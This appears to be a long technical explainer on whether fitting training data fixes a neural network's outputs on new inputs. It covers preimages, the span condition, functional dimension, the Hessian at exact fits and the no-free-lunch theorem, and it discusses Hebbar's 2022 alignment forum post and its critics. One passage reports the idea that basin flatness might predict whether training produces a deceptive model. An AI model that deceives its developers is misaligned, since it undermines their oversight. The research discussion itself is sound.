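# Does behaviour on the training data determine behaviour on new inputs? What loss landscape geometry can and cannot show about generalisation

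## What are a network's training behaviour, its preimage and its loss landscape?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs on a finite set of examples are close to outputs specified in advance. People usually want a network to give good outputs on inputs outside that set, and how well it does so is called generalisation. Many settings of the parameters can fit the same examples perfectly and still give different outputs elsewhere. Researchers in machine learning, and some in AI safety, have therefore asked how much people can infer about the rest of the function from its fit to the training data, and whether they can infer more from the shape of the training loss around a solution.

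### A network with eight parameters

Take a network that receives two numbers, p and q, and returns one. It has two hidden units. Each unit multiplies p and q by weights of its own, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the sum through the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an output weight and adds the two products:

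f(x, θ) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·ReLU(w₂·x + b₂)

The input is x = (p, q), and θ (theta) is the list of all the parameters. Each unit has two incoming weights, one bias and one output weight, so θ contains eight numbers, and each setting of the parameters is a point in eight-dimensional space. Language models have billions of parameters and many more layers, but the same definitions, given below, apply to them.

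Suppose the network is to learn exclusive-or (XOR), a standard toy problem in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The training set consists of the four input pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with targets 0, 1, 1 and 0. A loss function turns the gap between outputs and targets into a single number. Tanner's Oxford lecture slides, *Random DNN training landscape*, use half the average squared error for a very similar two-layer ReLU network, and we use the same loss here. It is zero when all four outputs are exactly right and positive otherwise.

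Gradient descent starts from random parameters and lowers the loss step by step. At each step, it computes how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, does the same with a small random batch of training examples at each step. Neither uses any input outside the training set.

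Four examples put four constraints on eight parameters. A network with more parameters than constraints from the training data is overparameterised, and normally many different parameter settings give it zero loss. Networks A and B are two examples that are easy to check by hand. Network A has the units ReLU(p − q) and ReLU(q − p), each with output weight 1, so it computes the absolute difference |p − q|. Network B has the unit ReLU(p + q) with output weight 1 and the unit ReLU(p + q − 1) with output weight −2.

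| Input (p, q) | Target | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | none | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | none | 2 | 0 |

Both networks have a training loss of exactly zero, but they give completely different outputs at the centre of the square. Such pairs can arise from ordinary training. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, ran gradient descent on XOR from random starting points and obtained six distinct two-unit ReLU networks that solve it. The six fall into two families that compute different functions. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it produce one fit to the training data rather than another.

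### From parameters to loss in three steps

Between the parameters and the loss lie two intermediate objects, and it pays to keep them apart:

parameters θ → whole function f(·, θ) → outputs on the training inputs F(θ) → loss L(θ)

The first arrow is the parameter-function map. It takes a parameter setting to the complete input-output function, with a value for every possible input. The second arrow keeps only that function's values on the D training inputs:

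F(θ) = (f(x₁, θ), f(x₂, θ), …, f(x_D, θ))

This list is the network's training behaviour. For networks A and B, D is 4 and the list is (0, 1, 1, 0). The third arrow compares the list with the targets and returns one number, the training loss. The loss therefore depends on the parameters only through F(θ).

Each arrow can map different things to the same thing. Networks with different functions can have the same training behaviour, as A and B do. Networks with different training behaviours can also have the same loss. For example, a network that returns (1, 1, 1, 0) and one that returns (0, 0, 1, 0) are each wrong by 1 on a single example, so both have a loss of 1/8.

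Following the arrows backwards gives sets of parameter settings. All the settings that compute one particular function form what Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call the fibre of that function. All the settings that give one particular list y of training outputs form the preimage of that training behaviour:

F⁻¹(y) = {θ : F(θ) = y}

Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, called this set a "behavior manifold" (a manifold is, roughly, a smooth curve or surface of any number of dimensions) and specified that its members behave alike "on the training set, not on all possible inputs". A preimage contains the whole fibre of every function that produces the list. Networks A and B are in the same preimage but different fibres. The set of all settings with a given nonzero loss is larger than a preimage. Hebbar points out that when the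 targets are numbers, only one list of outputs has zero loss, so the zero-loss set is the same as the preimage of that list.

Outputs in these definitions are exact numbers. An image classifier usually computes a score for each category and picks the category with the highest score. Two classifiers can therefore pick the same category for every training image but have different training behaviours, because their scores differ.

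### Same function, or only the same outputs on the data

Some differences between parameter settings in a preimage have no effect on the network's output for any input. Swapping the two hidden units of network B, along with all their weights, gives a different point in the eight-dimensional parameter space but the same sum for every input, because the order of addition does not matter. With ReLU, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its output weight by 3 also leaves every output unchanged. Both changes are parameter space symmetries, which *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines as transformations of the parameters that preserve the network's output on all inputs.

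*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts these copies for a layer of d hidden units. The units have d! orderings, a number with 158 digits when d is 100, and d scaling factors that vary continuously. Whether swaps and rescalings account for all the parameter settings that compute the same function depends on the architecture. Zhao and colleagues report proofs that, under certain conditions, swaps and sign flips account for all of them in tanh networks. ReLU networks can have further redundancy. For example, a single unit ReLU(ax + b) returns zero for every x when a and b are both 0, and also when a is 0 and b is −1, but no rescaling turns one setting into the other.

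Networks in the same fibre differ only in their internal workings, but those can differ greatly. Theiss and colleagues show that overparameterised networks computing exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity among their hidden activations.

Other movements through the preimage do change the function. Starting again from network B, we can gradually lower the first unit's bias from 0 to −0.5 while raising its output weight from 1 to 2 and lowering the second unit's output weight from −2 to −3. When the bias has dropped by t, setting the output weights to 1/(1 − t) and −(2 − t)/(1 − t) keeps the four training outputs at 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the loss stays at zero. But at the input (0.25, 0.25), which is not in the training set, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.

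The training loss alone cannot distinguish this path from a rescaling. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) warns that any local analysis in the raw parameter space includes directions that don't change the function, and recommends dividing out the symmetries first. This is sensible, but it removes only those directions. The path from network B remains because it changes what the network computes.

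By a rough count, the preimage has at least four dimensions, because there are eight parameters and each of the four training inputs ordinarily removes at most one dimension. Rescaling the two units accounts for two of these dimensions. Moving along the others changes the function on some inputs.

### Which inputs the question is about

A claim that two networks "behave the same" needs to specify which inputs it covers. Any two members of a preimage behave the same on the training inputs by definition.

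The question becomes statistical for new inputs from the same source as the training data, which are called in-distribution inputs. Suppose the source in the XOR example can produce any point in the unit square, and the training data happened to contain only the four corners. Then (0.5, 0.5) is an in-distribution input. Developers usually care about the network's average error over the square, and they estimate it by testing the network on examples from the source that they kept out of training.

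Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source than the training data. For example, the point (2, 0) lies outside the square, and network A returns 2 there while network B returns 0. Two networks might have the same average error over the square and still give different outputs at such points, so a good result on held-out examples is much weaker evidence about how a network behaves on inputs from elsewhere.

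Zhao and colleagues draw similar distinctions among symmetries. Some transformations preserve the output on every input, some only on a given batch of data, and some preserve only an average over one distribution. They write that networks related in the last way should perform similarly on data from that distribution, but that this is not guaranteed for data from others. Even within the distribution, individual predictions can change while the average stays the same. In their example of a linear model, any change that preserves the prediction at the average input also preserves the average signed error.

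### Curvature, flatness and basins

The loss landscape is the training loss seen as a surface over the space of parameter settings. Each setting is a location, and its loss is the height there. With two parameters the surface can be pictured as ordinary terrain, but with more the terrain is only an analogy, and mathematicians describe the surface by its derivatives.

The first derivatives of the loss give its slope, which is zero at the bottom of a smooth valley. The second derivatives give the rate at which the slope changes. The Hessian is the square table of all the second derivatives, one for each pair of parameters. It records the curvature in every direction, which is why people often call it the curvature matrix, as *Hessian and Curvatures in Machine Learning* notes. At a minimum of the loss, a large curvature in some direction means that the loss climbs steeply that way.

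A direction is flat at a given point if the training loss does not change along it near that point. The loss then has zero curvature in that direction, but a direction with zero curvature is not always flat. For example, the curve t⁴ has a second derivative of zero at t = 0 but still rises on both sides.

Flatness is how little the training loss rises when the parameters move away from a solution, and sharpness is the opposite. Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of sharpness. They may report the largest curvature in any direction, the sum of the curvatures, or the average rise in loss under random changes of a fixed size to the parameters.

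A basin is a connected region of parameter space in which the loss does not exceed some chosen low level. All the networks on the path from network B lie in one basin, although they give different outputs at (0.25, 0.25). A basin can also be unbounded. A ReLU unit's incoming weights can grow without limit while its output weight shrinks to compensate, so zero-loss regions extend to infinity. Hebbar concludes that a basin's literal volume means little. He proposes weighting each part of parameter space by how likely training is to start there, or adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. The local learning coefficient, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, measures how fast the volume of low-loss parameters around a solution shrinks as the permitted loss falls.

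### How the question came up in AI alignment

Hebbar's post appeared in May 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, the main discussion site for researchers who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, in new situations as well as in training. It centred on the behavioural gradient, the vector of derivatives of the network's output on one input with respect to every parameter. Hebbar argued that when these vectors are linearly dependent across training inputs, the preimage can have extra dimensions and the basin is flatter.

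Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained in a comment under the post why flatness might matter. Some people think SGD is more likely to find flatter basins because they are in some sense bigger. If so, understanding flatness might help predict whether training will produce, for instance, a deceptive model or an honest one. Shah added that the evidence for the premise had not seemed conclusive to him.

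Spencer Becker-Kahn then wrote critical notes that redid the mathematics more carefully, and a commenter on those notes objected to the definition of a preimage. Members of a preimage have to agree only on the training inputs, the commenter argued, so a preimage always includes models with arbitrarily crazy behaviour everywhere else, even on inputs very close to the data. In that respect it resembles a cylinder more than a ball. Each function can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its outputs on all possible inputs. Fixing D of the coordinates and leaving the others free gives a cylinder that extends infinitely in the free directions. A ball around a function, with distance measured by the average difference in outputs over some source of inputs, would contain only functions that mostly agree with it on that source.

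Since trained networks do generalise, the commenter also concluded that learning must land on very unusual points of the preimage, and that it is unclear what the preimage as a whole has to do with those points.

"Always" is too strong for a network of fixed size. A straight line has two parameters, so if it must pass through two given points with different horizontal positions, its preimage is a single parameter setting. How far along the cylinder a given network can reach depends on its architecture and the training inputs.

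## When does fitting the training data fix the output on a new input?

For a linear model, this question has an exact answer. For example, suppose the model f(x, θ) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ is trained on the input (1, 0, 0) with target 1 and the input (0, 1, 0) with target 2. An exact fit needs θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 2, but θ₃ doesn't affect the fit because x₃ is 0 in both inputs. The preimage of this training behaviour is therefore the line of all parameter settings (1, 2, t), where t is any real number.

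All these settings return 3 on the new input (1, 1, 0), because the model multiplies t by zero. On (0, 0, 1) they return t, so fitting the training data does not constrain that output. The t a network ends up with depends on the learning method.

### The span condition

In a linear model, all exact fits agree on a new input if and only if it lies in the span of the training inputs, meaning that we can build it by multiplying the training inputs by numbers and adding the results. The input (1, 1, 0) is the sum of the two training inputs, so every exact fit gives it the same output. No combination of them gives (0, 0, 1), so exact fits can disagree on that input.

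The proof takes a few lines. Call the training inputs x₁, …, x_D, their targets y₁, …, y_D and the new input x*.

- Suppose x* is in the span, so that x* = c₁x₁ + … + c_Dx_D. Then every exact fit returns θ·x* = c₁y₁ + … + c_Dy_D, whatever the rest of θ looks like.
- Suppose x* is not in the span. Split it into a part s that is in the span and a remainder r that is perpendicular to every training input. The remainder is not zero. Adding k·r to θ changes no training output, because r·xᵢ = 0 for each i, but it changes the output on x* by k·|r|². Since k can be any number, the output on x* can take any value.

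Statisticians call a quantity estimable if it is the expected value of some weighted sum of the observations. *The Four Types of Estimable Functions*, from the manual for the statistics program SAS, derives the same condition for noisy data: a linear combination of the parameters is estimable if and only if its coefficients are a linear combination of the rows of the data table. *Chapter 16 Gauss-Markov Theory* sets up a standard example with three groups of four measurements, modelling each measurement as a common level plus an effect of its group. The data fix each group's average and the difference between any two groups, but not a single group's effect, because raising the common level by 1 and lowering every group effect by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged.

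The condition involves only the inputs. Changing the targets can change the output on a new input, but not whether the fit determines it. Distance from the data doesn't matter either. The input (1000, −1000, 0) is far from both training examples, yet every exact fit returns −1000 on it. The input (1, 1, 0.01) is close to (1, 1, 0), where every exact fit returns 3, but its output is 3 + 0.01t, which is 13 when t is 1000.

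An output that the training data leaves open can still be confined to a narrow range. If t stays between −10 and 10, the output on (1, 1, 0.01) lies between 2.9 and 3.1. The span condition determines whether exact fits can give different outputs, and how much those outputs can differ depends on how far apart the fits can be in parameter space.

### Neural networks near a solution

A neural network's output is not linear in its parameters, but it is nearly linear over short distances. If g(x) is the behavioural gradient on input x and δ is a small change to the parameters, then

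f(x, θ + δ) ≈ f(x, θ) + g(x)·δ

This has the same form as the linear model, with g(x) in place of the input and δ in place of the parameters. (In the linear model, g(x) is x.) So the same proof applies to small parameter changes. To first order, the output on a new input can change while every training output stays fixed, unless the new input's behavioural gradient lies in the span of the training inputs' behavioural gradients.

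In network B from the XOR example, some training inputs fall exactly on the corner of a ReLU, where it has no derivative. Network C, which computes 2·ReLU(p + q − 0.5) − 6·ReLU(p + q − 1.5), avoids this problem and also fits all four examples. If a unit with output weight a receives a positive sum z, the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the unit's two incoming weights, bias and output weight are ap, aq, a and z. If z is negative, all four are zero.

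| Input | Output of C | Gradient, unit 1 | Gradient, unit 2 | In the span of the training gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), training | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | |
| (0, 1), training | 1 | 0, 2, 2, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | |
| (1, 0), training | 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | |
| (1, 1), training | 0 | 2, 2, 2, 1.5 | −6, −6, −6, 0.5 | |
| (0.5, 0.5), new | 1 | 1, 1, 2, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes |
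| (0.4, 0.4), new | 0.6 | 0.8, 0.8, 2, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | no |
| (0.1, 0.2), new | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes |

The gradient at (0.5, 0.5) is the average of the gradients at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so small movements through the preimage leave that output at 1 but can change the output at (0.4, 0.4). The training input (0, 0) imposes no local constraint because neither unit is active there, so the four examples remove only three of the eight degrees of freedom.

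All of this holds only near network C. Network A fits the same four examples and returns 0 at (0.5, 0.5). Network B returns 0.3 at (0.1, 0.2), and a continuous path of zero-loss networks connects C to B. Along that path, the first unit's bias rises from −0.5 to 0. Once the bias passes −0.3, the unit responds to (0.1, 0.2), and the gradient at that input is no longer zero.

Even without such corners, the first-order test can go wrong in both directions. A model with a single parameter, f(x, θ) = θx₁ + θ²x₂, is enough to show it:

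- If the only training example is (0, 1) with target 0, the only exact fit is θ = 0. The training gradient there is 0 and the gradient on the new input (1, 0) is 1, so the test classes that output as open. In fact it can only be 0.
- If the only training example is (0, 0) with target 0, every θ is an exact fit. At θ = 0 the gradient on the new input (0, 1) is zero, so the test classes that output as fixed. But moving θ to 0.1 changes it to 0.01.

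The first error cannot happen when the training gradients are linearly independent. The implicit function theorem then guarantees that the preimage is a smooth surface near θ, and every direction that is free to first order is the start of a real path along it. The second error remains possible, because an output is only guaranteed to stay constant along a smooth zero-loss path if its gradient stays in the span of the training gradients at every point.

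### How many constraints the data impose

Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) quantified this in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*. The batch functional dimension at a parameter setting is the number of linearly independent behavioural gradients from a given batch of inputs. If a network has several outputs, each has its own gradient. The functional dimension at that setting is the largest such number over all finite batches.

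The number of parameters minus the functional dimension counts the independent parameter directions that, to first order, change no output on any input. Rescaling a ReLU unit is one such direction. The functional dimension minus the batch functional dimension counts the independent directions that, to first order, change the output on some input but not on the batch. If the batch is the training set, this second difference measures how many independent ways the function can change near the current parameters while its training outputs stay the same.

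One of their examples has one input, two hidden units and seven parameters:

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(2x − 5) + ReLU(−x + 4) + 1)

Its graph has three straight pieces: 5 − x up to x = 2.5, then x up to 4, then 2x − 4. The functional dimension is 5. Three slopes, two bends and a height make six quantities, but the middle slope always equals the sum of the outer two, because both units are active there. Rescaling accounts for the other two parameters. Computing the matrix of gradients for particular training sets gives the following counts.

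| Training inputs | Independent gradients | Open directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6, 3 | 5 | 0 |

Each independent gradient removes one degree of freedom. The inputs 0 and 1 determine the left-hand line, so the input 2, which lies on the same piece, adds no further constraint. The inputs 5 and 6 determine the right-hand line and, with it, the slope of the middle piece. A single input on the middle piece then fixes its height.

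With those five inputs, every exact fit near the original network computes the same function, but more distant fits can compute different ones. The network ReLU(2 − x) + 2·ReLU(x − 3.5) + 3 has the same architecture (its outer ReLU has no effect, since the sum is always positive) and gives the same five outputs: 5, 4, 6, 8 and 3. But at x = 2.5 it returns 3, where the original returns 2.5. The two networks lie on separate pieces of the preimage, because the only parameter changes near the original that preserve the five outputs are rescalings, which never change the function. Data that is redundant locally can still rule out distant fits. For example, a sixth training point at x = 3.5 would add no independent gradient, but it would rule out one of the two networks, since the original returns 3.5 there and the other returns 3.

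Grigsby and colleagues also found that the count depends on more than the function. Two settings of the same seven-parameter architecture both compute ReLU(x + 1):

- ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 1), with a functional dimension of at least 4
- ReLU(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 2)), with a functional dimension of 2

Suppose the training inputs are 1 and 2. At the lower setting, a single unit handles both of these and the new input −0.5, so the output on −0.5 is fixed to first order. At the upper setting, a different unit handles negative inputs, so the output on −0.5 is locally free. Even someone who knew the whole function and all the training data would need to look at the parameters to tell which new outputs were locally free.

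For larger networks, Grigsby and colleagues describe a batch that is sure to supply every available constraint at a typical parameter setting. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function on each. If the network takes n input numbers, n + 1 well-placed points inside every region are enough, because the gradient at any other point in a region lies in the span of the gradients at those n + 1. A network with 1,000 inputs would therefore need 1,001 points in each region, and the number of regions is hard to compute. Fewer points can be enough, as five were in place of six above, but Grigsby and colleagues expect a batch that is small compared with the number of parameters to fall short. A training set that imposes far more constraints than there are parameters could in principle reach the full functional dimension. All nearby parameter settings that fit the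 training data exactly would then give the same output on any new input.

### Restricting the function class

The other way to fix more outputs is to allow fewer functions. Two points fix a straight line, but they determine no other output if quadratic curves are also allowed. Adding any nonzero multiple of (x − x₁)(x − x₂) to the line keeps its values at both points and changes its value at every other x. In general, d + 1 points fix a polynomial of degree at most d.

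The number of parameters is a poor measure of how restricted a class is. Grigsby and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one input and one unit in each layer has a functional dimension of at most 4, however many layers it has. With 100 layers, this network has 200 parameters but at most four degrees of freedom.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, give an example in which the choice of function class decides most of the answers. They sampled sin(x² + y²) at 1,200 points in a quarter ring with radius between 1 and 2.2, then asked about points with radius between 2.2 and 4. If we assume that the function depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats whenever u grows by 2π, then 56.3% of the distant points have a value of u that is a whole number of periods away from one in the training region. The data fix the output at those points, ignoring the gaps between samples.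 The other 43.7% stay open unless we also assume the sine formula itself, which gives an answer everywhere. As in the linear model, distance from the training data is misleading, since the points with determined answers were on average farther from their nearest training point than the others (1.16 against 0.82).

The assumption of periodicity came from a program that searched through formulas built from a fixed list of operations, including the sine. It could not have come from the data, because the training region covers only 0.61 of one period. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from the list, the program returned a wrong formula that also fit the training data much worse.

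Restricting the class of functions can fix the output on new inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the output is correct. For example, a straight line fitted to two points on a parabola gives a definite output for every other input, and all of those outputs are wrong.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

At the opposite extreme, the class contains every possible function. If there are finitely many inputs, a lookup table with a separate parameter for each input can represent this class. The behavioural gradients of different inputs are then perpendicular, so the gradient of an unseen input is never in the span of the gradients of the training inputs. Fitting the training data therefore does not determine the output on any unseen input.

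The no-free-lunch theorem is about the average error over this class. In its simplest form, there are m possible inputs, each with a correct label of 0 or 1, and a learning algorithm is given the labels of n < m of them. The algorithm can be any rule that turns labelled examples into a labelling of all the inputs. Its error is the fraction of unseen inputs that it labels wrongly. Averaged over all 2^m possible labellings, with equal weight on each, this error is exactly 1/2 for every algorithm.

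*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways of labelling them tasty or not. After someone has tasted six kinds, four of the labellings are still possible, one for each way of labelling the last two. Whatever a learning algorithm predicts for those two, it gets both right in one of the four cases, one right in two cases and neither right in one. Its average accuracy over the four cases is 1/2, the same as for an algorithm that predicts the opposite of every pattern in the data.

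A more general form allows the labels to be random and averages uniformly over the probabilities of each label. It also covers only inputs outside the training set, and it depends on the error measure. Under squared error, for example, always predicting 0.5 gives a lower average error than always predicting 1.

The theorem depends on giving every labelling the same probability. This amounts to tossing a separate fair coin for each input's label, so the labels of some inputs carry no information about the labels of others. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects to the uniform assumption because it makes training data useless as evidence about test labels. The theorem therefore does not imply that learning fails on real data, that all learning methods are equally good in practice, or that a trained network's outputs on new inputs are no better than random.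 David Wolpert, whose paper *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* is the usual source for the theorem, wrote that he was making no claim about how algorithms compare in the real world.

Wolpert claimed that nobody has a formal justification for using an algorithm until they show that it suits the real distribution of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert gives no good reason to start from a uniform distribution. In their view, he assumes a world in which learning is impossible and then concludes that no algorithm learns. They accept a weaker conclusion that needs no averaging, which is that any rule that works from data alone does badly on some problem where another rule does well. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a result of this type. For any algorithm and any set of inputs whose size is even and greater than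 four, there is a labelling on which the algorithm has an error of at least 1/10 with probability at least 1/10, although a perfect classifier exists.

A counting argument suggests that the uniform average is very unlike real problems. The Kolmogorov complexity of a labelling is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. There are fewer than 2^(m−20) programs shorter than m − 20 bits, so fewer than one labelling in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits. Nearly all of the theorem's average therefore comes from labellings with no pattern to find. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit that structure well. This is an empirical claim, which neither the theorem nor the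 fit to the training data can establish.

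## What does the shape of the training loss record, and what does it leave out?

The span condition compares the behavioural gradient of a new input with those of the training inputs. When a model fits the training data exactly under squared error, the curvature of the training loss depends only on the training gradients, so checking the condition also requires the new input's gradient.

### The Hessian at an exact fit

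The formula is simplest when the loss is the sum of the squared errors:

L(θ) = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ)²

(The loss in the XOR example was this sum divided by 8, which divides every curvature by 8 as well.) Let gᵢ be the behavioural gradient on training input xᵢ. Differentiating L twice gives

H = 2 Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + 2 Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ) Sᵢ

Here gᵢgᵢᵀ is the square table of all products of two components of gᵢ, and Sᵢ is the table of second derivatives of the network's output on xᵢ. At an exact fit every error is zero, so the second sum disappears. If G is the matrix whose columns are the training gradients, what remains is the formula in Hebbar's post:

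H = 2GGᵀ

The curvature in a direction v is then 2 Σᵢ (gᵢ·v)², where gᵢ·v is the rate at which the i-th training output changes as the parameters move along v. The curvature is zero exactly when no training output changes to first order. H and G therefore have the same rank (number of linearly independent columns), and a network with N parameters has N − rank(G) independent directions of zero curvature.

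Network C fitted the XOR data with eight parameters and had three linearly independent training gradients, so its Hessian has rank 3 and there are five independent directions of zero curvature. Raising the first unit's output weight changes the outputs on (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) at rates of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the curvature in that direction is 2(0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25) = 5.5.

The formula includes no new inputs. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, a forum post about abandoning this line of research, gives a related reason for looking past the Hessian. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs only measure how far the outputs are from their targets, and the interesting information about the network is in G. The post points out that G is also the core of the neural tangent kernel, a table of dot products between behavioural gradients, which researchers use to model generalisation.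 But predicting the output for a new input with that kernel requires the dot products between that input's gradient and the training gradients, which have to be computed from the network because H does not contain them.

The formula requires the model to fit the training data exactly. Suppose a model with one parameter returns θ² on its only training input, and the target is −1. The loss is (θ² + 1)², which is smallest at θ = 0. The behavioural gradient is zero there, so GGᵀ is zero too, but the curvature of the loss is 4. Hebbar first claimed that the two ranks match at every local minimum, but in the discussion under the post he limited the guarantee to exact fits.

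Other losses put an extra matrix between G and Gᵀ, containing the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, which can lower the rank of the product. For example, a classifier usually converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the same probabilities if every score rises by the same amount. A parameter change that causes such a rise therefore changes the training behaviour but not the loss. Hebbar avoids this by treating the probabilities as the outputs.

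### Discarded information and flat directions

To find out which solutions training prefers, Hebbar started from the dimension of the preimage. With D training inputs, the preimage has N − D dimensions where the gradients for those inputs are linearly independent. In general it has at most N − rank(G) dimensions near a given setting, so it can have more than N − D only where the gradients are linearly dependent.

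Hebbar argues that the gradients are dependent because networks discard information. Suppose m training inputs produce identical activations at some layer. The rest of the network receives the same numbers for all of them, so their gradients agree in every later parameter and can differ only in the P earlier ones. At most P + 1 of the m gradients can be linearly independent, so they must be dependent if m > P + 1. (Hebbar put the threshold at m > P, which is one too low. The model a·w·x + c has one early parameter, w, and when w is 0 the inputs 1 and 2 produce the same activation, but their gradients are independent if a is not 0.) ReLU units strengthen the effect, because a unit that is inactive on several inputs has zero derivatives for its incoming weights on all of them.

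Both of Network C's hidden units respond only to the sum p + q, so every input with p + q = 1 produces the same hidden activations, 0.5 and 0. The gradients at (0, 1) and (1, 0) are still independent, because the derivatives for the incoming weights differ. But the gradient at any point between them is a weighted average of the two, so adding a thousand more training examples there, all with target 1, would impose no further local constraint.

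*On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) proves a precise bound of this kind for ReLU networks with one output, at typical parameter settings. The bound uses a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each path through the network. An entry is 0 if a silent unit blocks the path. Otherwise it is the input number at which the path starts, or 1 if the path starts at a bias. The rank of this matrix is an upper limit on the rank of G. For network C the four rows are

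- (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for the input (0, 0)
- (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for (0, 1)
- (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for (1, 0)
- (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for (1, 1)

and their rank is 3, the same as the rank of G.

The last step of Hebbar's argument assumes that training favours flatter basins, a premise Shah had doubts about. Hebbar expected that, all else being equal, training would reach a solution set with more dimensions from a larger region of parameter space. If so, training would favour networks that discard information about their inputs. Only the equality of ranks in this argument is exact. The link between dependence and dimension is an inequality, and Hebbar described the link between flatness and low rank as a correlation.

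### Objections to the argument

Becker-Kahn accepted the basic calculus but doubted that much followed from it. One reservation is that linearly dependent gradients allow the preimage to have extra dimensions but don't guarantee them. Suppose the output on the only training input is u² + v², where u and v are the parameters, and the target is 0. The gradient is zero at the origin, so the bound allows a two-dimensional preimage, while the usual count, N − D, gives one dimension. The preimage is actually a single point, because u² + v² is zero only when both parameters are. If the output is u² instead, the gradient at the origin is still zero, but the preimage is the whole line u = 0. The Hessian of the loss at the origin is zero in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the point from the line.

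The dimension count also requires more parameters than constraints, and Becker-Kahn noted that it is common to have far more data points than parameters. For example, a model with one parameter θ and two training inputs might return θ on one and θ² on the other, so the possible output pairs form a parabola. The preimage of a pair on the parabola is a single value of θ, and the preimage of any other pair is empty. Hebbar replied that he had meant only the overparameterised case and should have said so at the start.

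Becker-Kahn also worried that "information loss" might be another name for low rank, and asked whether low rank always indicates it. It does not, as shown by the network f(x) = c₁c₂c₃x with all three weights equal to 1, trained on the inputs 1 and 2 with targets 1 and 2. The gradients are (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2), so G has rank 1, but the network computes f(x) = x and discards no information. The preimage is the surface c₁c₂c₃ = 1, which has one dimension more than N − D, and every setting of the weights on it computes the same function.

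The broadest criticism was that the written mathematics used no significant fact about neural networks. It would apply to almost any smooth function of many parameters, so Becker-Kahn did not expect it to lead to a substantial result about deep learning. Better results would probably have to use random initialisation, gradient descent or the structure of the layers. Hebbar answered that the post's accompanying video made the claim specific to neural networks, in an analysis of degeneracy in ReLU networks. By then, though, he no longer believed the precise form of that claim was relevant to practical networks. He thought an approximate version might be salvageable but would be of dubious value.

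Hebbar's experiments had already given him reasons for doubt. In networks with about 20 parameters and 4 data points, he found that neither the dimension of a solution set nor the complexity of its circuit predicted well which solution training would find. On very small datasets, training found solutions with dependent gradients less often in more overparameterised networks, yet different runs generalised more consistently. He guessed that less flat basins had become more available, and said he was quite confused.

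Comments under the post suggest that the dimension count omits the number of basins and their steepness. Oliver Sourbut proposed that the largest basins might be so few that they contribute little of the total volume, and Hebbar thought this roughly right. Swapping hidden units creates copies of a solution, but swapping two units with identical weights leaves the point unchanged, so solutions with redundant units have fewer copies. Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that steepness in the non-flat directions also affects the volume. Multiplying the curvature in one direction by 10,000 makes the low-loss region 100 times narrower in that direction. If this happens in ten directions, the volume falls by a factor of 10²⁰, which could easily outweigh an extra flat direction of limited width.

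Hebbar later wrote that, overall, he did not think the post had held up well. The identity H = 2GGᵀ still holds, but it is doubtful whether one can infer from it which solutions training finds.

### Beyond second derivatives

The local learning coefficient, usually written λ, can distinguish loss surfaces that the Hessian cannot. It is based on the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum, which shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes with an additional logarithmic factor (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*). For the loss w², this low-loss region is an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. A comment under *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* extends this to higher even powers. Their second derivatives at the minimum are all zero, but λ is 1/4 for w⁴ and 1/6 for w⁶ because the valley floor gets broader.

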